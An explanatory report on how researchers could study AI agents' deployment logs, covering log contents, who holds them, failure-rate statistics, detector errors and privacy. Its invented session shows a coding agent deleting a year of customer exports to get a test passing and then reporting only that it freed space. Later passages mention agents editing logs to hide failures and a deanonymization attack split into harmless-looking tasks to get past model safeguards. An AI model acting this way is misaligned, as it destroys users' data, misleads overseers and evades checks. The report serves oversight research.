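# Researcher access to the deployment logs of AI agents

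## What an agent's log contains and who holds it

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or editing files. While an agent works, the software around it usually records its instructions, its actions and their results. This record is called a deployment log if the agent was doing real work rather than being tested. Deployment logs are the best evidence of how often agents fail in practice, and AI companies and their customers hold nearly all of them. Researcher access is the problem of how academics, independent evaluators and other outsiders could study these logs, or at least learn something reliable from them, without exposing the people and businesses whose work they record.

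The session below is invented but plausible. A developer at a small company has asked a coding agent to fix a failing test.

| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Instruction | The nightly import test is failing. Find out why and get it passing. |
| 14:02:31 | Tool call | `pytest tests/test_import.py` |
| 14:03:05 | Result | 1 failed: no space left on device |
| 14:03:20 | Tool call | `du -sh data/*` |
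| 14:03:22 | Result | 41G data/customer_exports_2025; 0.3G data/import_tmp |
| 14:03:40 | Tool call | `rm -r data/customer_exports_2025` |
| 14:03:44 | Result | exit code 0 |
| 14:03:50 | Tool call | `pytest tests/test_import.py` |
| 14:04:21 | Result | 1 passed |
| 14:04:30 | Final report | The import test passes again. The disk was full, so I freed some space. |

Each command that the agent runs is a tool call, meaning one action through a tool, and this log contains four. A session is all the linked messages and tool calls that belong to one piece of work, in this case everything from the instruction to the report. Most real sessions are longer. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The median session had 25 tool calls. The mean was 101, because about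 one session in a hundred had more than 1,400.

### What the log adds and what it leaves out

The agent's report is true but incomplete. The disk was full, the agent freed some space, and the test passes. The report omits that a year of customer exports is gone, and a code review wouldn't reveal the loss because the agent changed no code.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap on GitHub, where many programmers share and review code. Agents there submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change for others to check. The pull request contains the result, but only the log records which files the agent read, which commands it ran and how it responded when tests failed. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), written by two employees of the software vendor JFrog, points out that the commit, the saved change, also doesn't identify the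 session, model or tools that produced it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, including the developer's standing instructions and the list of available tools. Execution is the loop of reasoning, tool calls, results and errors. The outputs are the final answer and, in a test, the grade. They object that a pass-or-fail grade leaves out the execution, so an agent that fails over a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code. The invented session would pass under this kind of grading.

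Some logs also contain the model's written reasoning, which might show whether the agent thought the exports were junk or recognized them. However, a model's stated reasoning does not always match what drives its actions, and not every copy of a log includes it in readable form. Zhu and colleagues found only encrypted reasoning text in the logs that Claude Code and Codex leave on a developer's machine.

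Even a complete log leaves out much of what one would want to know about the deletion. It may not show that the developer had agreed the day before, in another session, that old exports could be deleted, or that the agent was working in a disposable copy of the system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says the company cannot tell from its own data whether the financial trades that agents order are executed, or whether a person later reviews an agent's work. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) had a related problem when rebuilding users' files from logs. The logs contained what the tools returned but no snapshot of the machine, so the researchers had to infer the rest. Reviewers accepted 82.6% of the reconstructed workspaces.

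Logs may attribute an instruction to a user who didn't write it. *TraceDance* (2026) found that people had written 74.8% of the messages attributed to users in Claude Code sessions, but only 30.8% in sessions of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The surrounding software had generated the rest, including reminders and scheduled wake-up messages. To count unrequested actions, a researcher therefore has to establish first who made the requests. The log is then enough to count unrequested deletions, but counting harmful ones requires facts from elsewhere, such as whether a backup existed.

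### Why benchmark logs are no substitute

Several prominent leaderboards publish agent logs from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, so outsiders can already get plenty of them. These logs look much like deployment logs and are useful for learning what kinds of failure to look for. Researchers cannot use them to measure how often agents fail in real use, because somebody other than a user chose the tasks, started the agent and set the conditions.

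Real sessions differ from benchmarks most obviously in their mix of tasks. Shi and colleagues sampled about 20,000 real sessions from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 concerned code, and compared them with SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark built from reported problems in public software. The real requests covered a much wider range of tasks than SWE-bench, which concentrates on fixing bugs. Real sessions can also be longer, because a benchmark task resembles a single request, while a session can accumulate many requests along with the files and errors from earlier work.

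A benchmark's mix of tasks can be brought closer to real traffic by weighting its results or by building it from real sessions. Shi and colleagues built theirs from real sessions, cutting the 14,603 sessions to 129 tasks while matching the spread of real requests. But they had to exclude tasks that depended on missing private files, or on logged-in services or internal systems they could not reproduce, and an agent can do a great deal of damage in those settings. They also dropped trivial edits, which may well be where agents fail least. A score on the 129 tasks is a fair way to compare agents, but it does not measure the share of real sessions that go wrong.

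Weighting also doesn't account for how people behave. Kirgis and colleagues reanalyzed a benchmark in which agents act as airline customer service and a second model plays the customer. They found that half of its 50 tasks contained errors or ambiguities. Without them, the average share of tasks that a model solved five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Two models with roughly equal scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, differed about fourfold in how often a persistent customer talked them into breaking company policy. The cost to an airline depends on how many of its customers persist in this way, which no benchmark measures.

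### Who holds the log

How the customer runs the agent determines whether the company that made the model has a full record of a session, scattered pieces of it, or nothing.

Suppose first that the developer in the example used Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. Anthropic can then link the requests and follow the work from start to finish. It keeps business customers' data for 30 days by default. Claude Code also saves a plain-text transcript on the user's machine for 30 days, unless the user changes the setting. Anthropic keeps consumer users' data for five years if they allow it to be used to improve models, and for 30 days if they don't. An archive of older consumer sessions would therefore come mostly from users who allowed this use.

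Now suppose the company had built its own agent on Anthropic's API, the interface through which other firms' software sends requests to a model. Each request includes the conversation up to that point, but Anthropic cannot reliably join separate requests into sessions, so it studied 998,481 individual tool calls instead. Such a sample could include the deletion and the instruction before it, but would not reliably link the deletion to the bland report that followed. This matters for any failure that consists of a sequence, such as an agent doing damage and then failing to mention it.

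In this case, the customer holds the fuller record. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the tools for running shell commands and operating a computer both work in the customer's environment, and screenshots from the computer tool stay there. If the customer buys the model through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud service, the cloud provider keeps any data that must be retained. Only the customer is likely to know whether anyone approved the deletion or restored the exports from a backup. This is awkward for researchers because the best-informed log holders are thousands of separate businesses, each with its own software and way of keeping records.

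Users can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own hardware with a coding agent such as OpenCode. The model's developer is then not involved in the session, and a log exists only if the user's software keeps one. Even a cooperative AI company could not give researchers access to these sessions.

Some business customers have zero-retention terms, under which Anthropic does not store prompts or replies after returning the answer, though the customer may keep its own log. But Anthropic now requires 30 days of retention for its newest and strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos in versions 5 to 5.2, unless it expressly authorizes otherwise. A cloud provider often holds those records. Anthropic may also keep sessions flagged by its safety systems for up to two years, whatever the contract.

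The one big public exception is GitHub, which displays the logs of agents that run on its own servers for public projects. Richards and colleagues collected 635,886 sessions from 40,565 such projects, including sessions that failed. By contrast, they note, Microsoft researchers who analyzed 13.5 million conversations with coding agents released only aggregate results. Researchers could calculate a real failure rate from the public collection, but it would be narrow, because GitHub's Copilot accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs and only about 2% of the popular projects surveyed used the service. GitHub also starts a new session whenever the developer sends the agent back to work, whereas Zhu and colleagues would count a further request within the same session, so failures per session in the two collections can't be compared without adjustment.

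### Internal deployment

When an AI company's own staff use its agents, the company is both the model developer and the customer, so this internal deployment needs to be treated separately from customer use. The company can read the whole log, ask the employee what they meant, and check whether a deleted folder was restored. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic could not inspect customers' data by hand because of privacy constraints, so it checked its automatic classifications against internal data where it could.

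Few of the promises that companies make to customers apply to internal logs. Employees still have some claim to privacy, but the larger obstacle to sharing these logs with outsiders is likely to be their content: unreleased models, research code, and details of the company's security. The company also has an interest in how its own agents' failures look. Even a company that wanted to share all its customer logs would have to deal with contracts and other people's secrets.

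The two populations would have different failure rates in any case. Staff at an AI company are unusually skilled users, may have models that nobody else has, and may give agents access to systems that no customer could. A low failure rate among them would be weak evidence about the rate at a hospital or a small shop. Internal logs are the relevant ones, however, for studying whether agents tamper with an AI company's own training or monitoring systems.

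### What logs should record, and for how long

Most of the detailed proposals come from people concerned with investigating incidents. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose that developers and deployers store, by default, the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, with timestamps and anonymized identifiers for the user and the session. They also want logs to record the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before and after the agent uses it. In the invented session, the log would then list the files in the exports folder before the deletion, which would show what the company lost.

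In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what a report on a security incident needs. Their list covers much of the same ground and adds questions of authority: who delegated the task, under whose identity the agent acted, and how much it could do without approval, both by design and in practice. Kainan and Hershman focus on linking each session to its outcome, using a signed record that connects the log to the affected commit. Their format makes the model's name optional. That may suit a company auditing its own code, but a researcher needs the name to calculate a failure rate for each model. Richards and colleagues found no model name for 25.3% of the GitHub sessions.

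None of this helps if someone can alter the log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite, and recommends storage that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) treats any record that the agent can rewrite as self-report, however detailed. An agent that edited the log to hide its failures would lower the measured failure rate by removing the cases that matter most. Signatures are a partial remedy because, as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, a valid signature does not prove that the log is complete or that its contents are true.

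Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping all logs for a default period, and longer when an investigation requires it or the stakes are higher, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases. EU law sets a minimum of six months for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Pustozerova and colleagues think this may be too short to catch an attack that builds up slowly, though they accept that keeping fuller logs for longer conflicts with the principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary.

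These proposals serve investigators better than researchers who want to measure rates. An investigator needs the sessions that went wrong, but measuring a rate also requires the ordinary sessions, or at least a count of them. A policy that extends storage only for suspicious or high-stakes cases deletes the ordinary ones first. Under a 30-day limit with a two-year exception for flagged sessions, a researcher who arrived after a year would find mostly suspected failures. Keeping a random sample of all sessions for the longer period would avoid this, but it would somewhat reduce the privacy of users who had done nothing to attract attention.

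## What it takes to measure how often agents fail

The base rate of a failure is the share of all real uses in which it happens. To calculate it, a researcher divides the number of uses that failed by the denominator, the total number of uses in which someone looked for failures. The result means little unless the researcher also states what counts as a failure, the unit of use, the population and the period. For example, "In 0.5% of sessions, agents delete files that nobody asked them to delete" specifies the failure and the unit, but not whose agents these were or when the sessions took place.

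### Failure, unit, population and period

Suppose the developer with the failing import test works at a company where 20 developers ran 1,000 agent sessions last month. The agents made 100,000 tool calls over 500 hours of work. Someone read every log and found eight unrequested deletions, spread over five sessions and three developers.

| Unit | Failures | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 8 deletions | 100,000 tool calls | 0.008% |
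| Session | 5 sessions with a deletion | 1,000 sessions | 0.5% |
| Developer | 3 developers affected | 20 developers | 15% |
| Hour of agent work | 8 deletions | 500 hours | 1.6 per 100 hours |

All four rates are correct, although the rate per developer is nearly 2,000 times the rate per tool call. The choice of unit can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the company switches to an agent that needs only half as many steps, and the next month's 1,000 sessions contain 50,000 tool calls and six deletions in four sessions. The rate per tool call rises from 0.008% to 0.012%, while the rate per session falls from 0.5% to 0.4%. A developer deciding whether to give the agent a task would want the rate per session. But a model developer that can't link API requests into sessions may only be able to calculate the rate per tool call, and converting between the two requires knowing how failures cluster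 within sessions.

Unrequested deletions are fairly easy to recognize in a log, but identifying many other failures takes judgment. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two people independently labeled the same 80 conversations using the same written definitions. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, which gives failure rates of 19% and 11%. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect, which suggests that a single person's count is usually too low.

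The measured failure rate depends on when the logs were recorded. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. For the typical kind, the rate varied more over the months one model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it. This may be partly because OpenAI adjusts a model's standing instructions after release. A researcher who compared one week of an old model with one week of a new one could easily mistake this variation for progress.

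### How many sessions it takes

Serious failures are probably rare, so a researcher may well read a large sample and find none, even though the true rate could be above zero. If the rate is p and the sessions are independent, the chance that none of n sessions fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

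Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if n sessions contain no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. After 300 clean sessions, the rate is probably below 1%, and after 30,000 it is probably below one in 10,000. Establishing that it is probably below one in a million takes about three million clean sessions. The 635,886 public sessions that Richards and colleagues collected from GitHub would not be enough for that, even if someone read them all and found no failures.

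Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that models answer billions of queries a day, so even very rare failures will happen. A failure rate of one in a million is still worth worrying about, because it would mean a thousand failures in every billion queries.

The same arithmetic shows what a planned sample could detect. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of any failure with a true rate of 0.003%. But one example may not be enough for anyone to notice a new kind of failure. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would reliably notice a new kind in their audit only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance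 of missing any of them. With about 700,000 samples, their detection threshold was therefore 0.00286%, nearly seven times what the rule of three would give.

Measuring a failure rate takes more data than bounding it. When failures are rare and independent, the 95% margin of error, as a fraction of the estimated rate, is roughly two divided by the square root of the number of failures found. A hundred failures give a margin of about 20% either way. If one session in 10,000 fails, finding that many takes about a million sessions.

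### Many sessions from few users

Real sessions are often not independent. A developer tends to reuse the same instructions, permissions and folder layout, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder for one developer may well do it again for that developer and never for anyone else. The thousandth session from the same user therefore adds much less information about how often agents fail than the first session from a new user.

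In the extreme case, a fault appears only on the machines of the 1% of users who have some unusual configuration. A researcher with logs from 100 users has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of having no affected user. Collecting 10,000 sessions per user instead of 100 does not reduce that chance.

For milder cases, survey statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per user and ρ measures how alike one user's sessions are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they all turn out the same way. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the number of independent sessions that would be about as informative. With three million sessions from 3,000 users and a ρ of only 0.01, the design effect is about 11, so the sessions are about as informative as 273,000 independent ones. If none of them failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one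 in 91,000 instead of one in a million.

A small collection of logs can miss common failures if its sessions come from few developers. The roughly 4,300 coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues gathered came from 43 developers. If a particular failure never appeared in them, the rule of three would put its rate below 0.07% of sessions. The same rule applied to developers would only put the share affected below 7%.

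A researcher can get a more realistic margin of error by resampling whole users. The researcher draws users at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, keeps all the sessions of each user drawn, and recalculates the failure rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a catalog of publicly reported agent incidents, resampling the websites that reported them instead of users. Of 336 incidents in which an agent acted, 81 (24%) had caused actual harm. Treating the records as independent gave an interval of 20% to 29%, and resampling whole websites widened it to 15% to 38%. The method doesn't help when a sample contains no failures, because every resample will also contain none.

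### When a detector reads the logs

One person would need about 125 working years to read three million sessions at five minutes each. In practice, a detector has to screen the sessions first, using a model or rule to flag suspected failures. Researchers describe the detector's errors by its sensitivity, which is the share of true failures that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless sessions that it does not flag.

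Suppose one session in 10,000 fails, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Few detectors for agent failures are likely to be this good. In 100,000 sessions it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | 100 | 99,890 | 99,990 |
| Total | 109 | 99,891 | 100,000 |

Only about one flag in 12 is a real failure, because harmless sessions are so much more common that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than real ones. Reporting the share of flagged sessions as the failure rate would overstate it by a factor of about 11. Trends in the number of flags would also be misleading. If the company halved its true failure rate, the number of flags would fall only from 109 to about 104. If an update to the detector lowered its specificity to 99.8%, the number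 would nearly double without any change in the agent.

A detector can also miss failures. The ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied had an automatic check on its conversations. In one batch of 100, the check flagged none, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model used as a judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. The notes had no effect because the software issued a failure only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A measured failure rate therefore depends on the sensitivity of the whole system, which can be far below that of the model inside it.

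These conversations were generated for testing and included difficult cases more often than real ones would, so the figures don't describe the brand's actual service. The check would probably miss the same kinds of mistakes elsewhere, though. It did best on mistakes visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, and worst on those that could only be recognized by comparing several turns, such as losing track of which order the customer had confirmed. Agents that work for hours have many more opportunities to make the second kind of mistake.

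### Correcting for the detector's errors

If the detector's error rates are known, a researcher can work back from the flags to the true rate. Write f for the share of sessions flagged, p for the true failure rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Flags come from real failures that the detector catches and from harmless sessions that it gets wrong:

f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, solve this for p, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

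p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, f is 0.00109, so the numerator is 0.00109 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.00009. Dividing by the denominator, 0.899, gives the correct answer of one in 10,000.

The correction is sensitive to small errors in specificity because its numerator is a small difference between much larger numbers. If the researcher assumed a specificity of 99.95% when it was really 99.9%, the corrected rate would be more than six times too high. If they assumed 99.85%, the rate would be negative. When *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to real data with only three labeled examples for estimating specificity, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) treats the correction as valid only when the share of flags is at least as large as the false-alarm rate, and otherwise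 sets the result to zero. This avoids negative rates, but a zero obtained this way is not evidence that failures never happen.

Both error rates have to come from a calibration sample, a set of sessions that people have labeled and the detector has also judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the size of this sample affects the result. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

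[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of sessions the detector read, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and failed sessions in the calibration sample. For common outcomes the labeling is manageable. In one of their examples the detector flags 30% of cases, and about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide.

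When p is one in 10,000, the factor p² makes the last term negligible, and most of the uncertainty comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about specificity. Even if the detector could read an unlimited number of sessions, a researcher would need nearly half a million hand-labeled harmless sessions just to get the margin of error down to the rate itself. A random sample of that size would contain about 47 real failures, and counting them directly would give a better estimate than the correction.

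The practical alternative is for people to read every flagged session. In the example, they would read 109 and confirm nine. This removes the false alarms, so specificity no longer affects the estimate. Dividing nine by the sensitivity of 90% gives ten failures in 100,000. With only nine confirmed cases, the margin is wide, roughly five to 19 in 100,000. The work is feasible, but somebody has to see the flagged logs. A company that withheld small counts to protect privacy might not release even the count of nine.

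Sensitivity is still hard to measure, because the missed failures are among the sessions that nobody reads. The example has one missed failure among 99,891 unflagged sessions, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would have a 1% chance of including it. Researchers can improve the odds by sampling more heavily where failures are more likely, such as among sessions that the detector almost flagged or in which the user complained. They then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare failures. Researchers can also plant known failures in otherwise ordinary logs and count how many the detector finds, though a detector may be better at finding planted failures than real ones.

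When the detector flags nothing, the correction gives zero or a negative number. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a result can't bound the true rate without independent human review. The review doesn't have to cover every session. If a labeled sample has already established the detector's sensitivity (Se), zero flags in n independent sessions still give an upper bound on the true rate of about 3/(n × Se). With 100 unflagged conversations and a sensitivity of 20%, the bound would be 15%. The ordering agent's check couldn't provide such a bound, because it had caught none of the 23 defects and its sensitivity might have been zero.

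A researcher also can't safely reuse a detector's error rates from another study. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that applying them to a different model assumes the detector makes the same errors on both. That assumption would fail for a new agent that worked in longer sessions or explained its mistakes more persuasively. The researcher would then need to label the new agent's raw logs or trust labels made by someone else.

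### Incident collections have no denominator

Most public evidence about agent failures consists of lists of incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where staff chose the ones they found most interesting from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, mainly Anthropic's reports on its own models, and METR believes that most of these happened in real use. Companies shared the last two anonymously. The incidents from Anthropic's reports include 13 with the model Mythos Preview and one with Opus 4.6. This could mean that Mythos Preview fails more, or just that Anthropic described that model's failures in more detail.

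METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

The Agent Incident Registry is larger, with 487 records from 2022 to 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates. They say the registry can't provide failure rates. It also counts each incident once, whether it was a campaign that hit thousands of people or the deletion of a single database.

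Percentages from such a registry are shares of published reports rather than of uses, though they are easily mistaken for failure rates. For fully autonomous agents, 54% of the reports involved actual harm, compared with 8% for assistants that act mainly when asked. This gap came mostly from the way people discover and publish incidents, so it doesn't show that autonomy makes agents several times more dangerous. Most of the reports about assistants came from security researchers who had found a weakness before anyone was hurt, while more than half of those about autonomous agents described attacks or accidents outside the laboratory. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for their whole catalog as if every group had the same mix of reports, they got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. These figures are shaky, because some of the cells behind the recalculation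 contain only one or two records.

OpenAI publishes cases of its own agents misbehaving and had listed 19 by mid-October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and the company discovered many of them only months later, including three of the four it added that week. A chart of these cases by month would therefore show a fall in recent months whether or not the agents had improved. At least one case occurred during testing, so the list also mixes customers' use with other settings.

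The number of cases depends on the unit here too. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" by September 26. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki. OpenAI acknowledges in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) that it had not publicly disclosed this episode. The posts could count as one incident or as 17,000, and the public count would have included none of them if outside researchers had not found them.

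Lists like these still prove that a kind of failure happens, and researchers can use them to decide what a detector should look for. A list of confirmed cases would also give a minimum rate if someone supplied the number of uses over the same period and population. Without that number, the same 19 cases could mean a minimum rate of one in a million (among 19 million sessions) or one in a thousand (among 19,000).

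### Rates that do have a denominator

The study by Williams and colleagues, all at OpenAI, comes much closer to a base rate. They mainly aimed to predict failures by replaying old conversations with a new model, but they also measured failures in real use to test those predictions. For GPT-5.4, they sampled about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release and had a language model grade the last reply in each for 20 defined kinds of misbehavior.

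One of these was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The measured rate was 35.2 per 100,000 replies. This figure has a definition, a unit, a population and a period. Because the sample is large, the sampling error is only about four or five per 100,000 either way if the replies are independent.

The grader's errors could matter more. OpenAI had validated its graders earlier, but it did not correct the published rates for their errors. For extremist content, the measured rate was 4.6 per 100,000. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 20,000 would produce about the same rate from false flags alone, so the true rate might be close to zero. It might also be higher than 4.6 if the grader missed many cases.

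The population is the larger problem for studying agents. The rates cover only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude business customers on the Enterprise plan, software built on OpenAI's API, and Codex, which are the settings where agents do much of their work. They also exclude conversations with attached files. Sheahan and Carroll point out that ChatGPT traffic contains far fewer agent-like conversations than Codex traffic. Williams and colleagues separately examined about 120,000 Codex sessions, but these came from OpenAI employees and were limited to sessions for which the full state of the code was available.

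OpenAI monitors agents that customers build on its API, but the resulting alerts are not enough to establish a failure rate. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and the system can miss problems or flag legitimate work. The monitoring covers requests through the company's Responses API but not through its Chat Completions interface. To calculate a failure rate from the alerts, someone would need the number of covered requests as the denominator and would have to check both flagged and unflagged sessions against the logs. For customers with zero-retention terms, an alert may come without a stated reason, and the log needed to check it may exist only on the customer's side.

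## Privacy: what agent logs reveal and why removing names is not enough

People who chat with an AI model choose what to tell it, but an agent looks things up for itself, and the log usually records whatever it opens. Suppose someone asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment. To find a free slot, the agent reads a week of calendar entries and a dozen emails. The user typed one sentence, but the log now contains a colleague's sick leave, a message from a lawyer, and the dates when the family will be away from home.

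Coding agents can collect equally sensitive material. An agent investigating why a program can't reach its database may print the configuration file, which often contains the database password. Removing names from the log doesn't make it safe, because the password works for anyone who has it.

Some of the logged material is about people who have never used the agent. In the invented session described earlier, a coding agent deleted a year of customer exports to free disk space. It would have been safer to look inside the folder first, perhaps by printing a few lines of a file, but the log would then have contained several customers' names, addresses and orders. These customers may have no account with the AI company and probably don't know that it holds their data.

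### What counts as anonymous

De-identification means removing names and other direct identifiers, such as email addresses and account numbers. In pseudonymous data, a code replaces these identifiers, and somebody keeps the information that links each code to a person. Anonymous data don't relate to any identified or identifiable person. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to pseudonymous data held by anyone who has a realistic way to link the codes to people, but not to anonymous data.

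In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the guidelines, companies should not call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. The EDPB also takes a broad view of which data relate to a person. A taxi company may collect its cars' locations only to plan routes, but the data still relate to the drivers if they show when each driver takes a break. By the same reasoning, a log of commands timed to the second relates to the developer, even if it contains only code.

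Pseudonyms help researchers measure failure rates by showing which sessions come from the same user. But a pseudonym that links 200 sessions also links everything they reveal about that person. The European Law Blog's *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* makes the general point that pseudonyms can help keep data confidential while making records easier to link. Issuing new pseudonyms for each study would at least stop researchers from combining one user's records across studies.

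### One session, three tests

The EDPB's draft guidelines would let a log holder treat data as anonymous if the data pass all three of its proposed tests. The public consultation ran until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), so the details may still change.

In the version of the session where the agent looked inside the exports before deleting them, a reader could still identify a customer from the log after software has removed every name, address and account number. One remaining line describes a customer in a small Welsh village who ordered a left-handed violin in March and complained that it arrived after her audition.

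Data pass the **No Record Isolation** test if no combination of details in them is unique to one person. The session fails because nobody else is likely to have run the same commands at the same seconds on a 41-gigabyte folder with that name. The violin order is probably unique too. The company could make the session less distinctive by rounding the times and removing the folder names, but a researcher needs the folder names to tell whether the agent deleted temporary files or customer records.

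**No Linkage.** According to McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, this test requires that nobody can link the data to another dataset about the same person. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) says a probable match counts as a link. The session could easily fail, because the developer might have asked on a public forum how to recover a folder called `customer_exports_2025`, and the violinist might have posted her complaint as a review. The EDPB gives opinion survey answers without demographic details as an example of data likely to pass, because nobody has recorded them anywhere else. Agent logs, by contrast, consist largely of copies of files and messages that also exist elsewhere.

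Data fail the **No Inference** test if someone can use them to draw a conclusion about an identifiable person that could affect that person and could not be drawn from general knowledge. The developer's manager might recognize the session and conclude that this developer let an agent destroy customer data. The finding that coding agents sometimes delete data when a disk is full reveals nothing about any particular developer. The EDPB suggests repeating the analysis without the person's record. If the conclusion stays the same, it came from the population rather than that person. Differential privacy turns a similar comparison into a mathematical guarantee. A failure rate calculated from many users would normally pass the test, but the logs used to calculate it would not.

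Data that fails a test isn't automatically personal. The log holder then has to consider who might obtain the data and whether they could identify someone by means they are reasonably likely to use. The answer can differ by recipient. If a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute, the records may be anonymous for the institute even though the hospital can still identify the patients. An AI company could try the same with de-identified logs.

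A dataset of a million agent sessions would be difficult to anonymize, because the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats a whole dataset as personal if even one person in it is identifiable, unless the recipient handles the identifiable part separately. A contract that forbids researchers to re-identify people also counts for less than a law against it, since the parties can revise or ignore a contract. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification faster and cheaper.

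### How often re-identification works

Long before language models, researchers and reporters could identify people from very little information. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, studied film ratings that Netflix had published without names. An attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and their dates to within two weeks could single out that subscriber's record 99% of the time. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of names. Barbaro and Zeller of *The New York Times* soon traced user 4417749 to a widow in Georgia who had searched for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname.

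Tracing the AOL user took reporters' time, and language models have made such work much faster. Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles for *Beyond Memorization* (2023) and had people label attributes such as location, income and sex. Models guessed these attributes from the users' comments alone, and the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. A few correct attributes can reduce a large population to a short list of candidates, even though they don't fully re-identify someone.

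Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, went further and searched for the people behind the data. Anthropic had published interviews with professionals about how they use AI, including 125 with scientists. Li used ordinary models with web search to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works, and in some cases to a single person. Scientists who describe their own research are unusually easy to find, so the success rate for ordinary users would probably be lower. But the attack required little skill, and Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting it into harmless-looking tasks.

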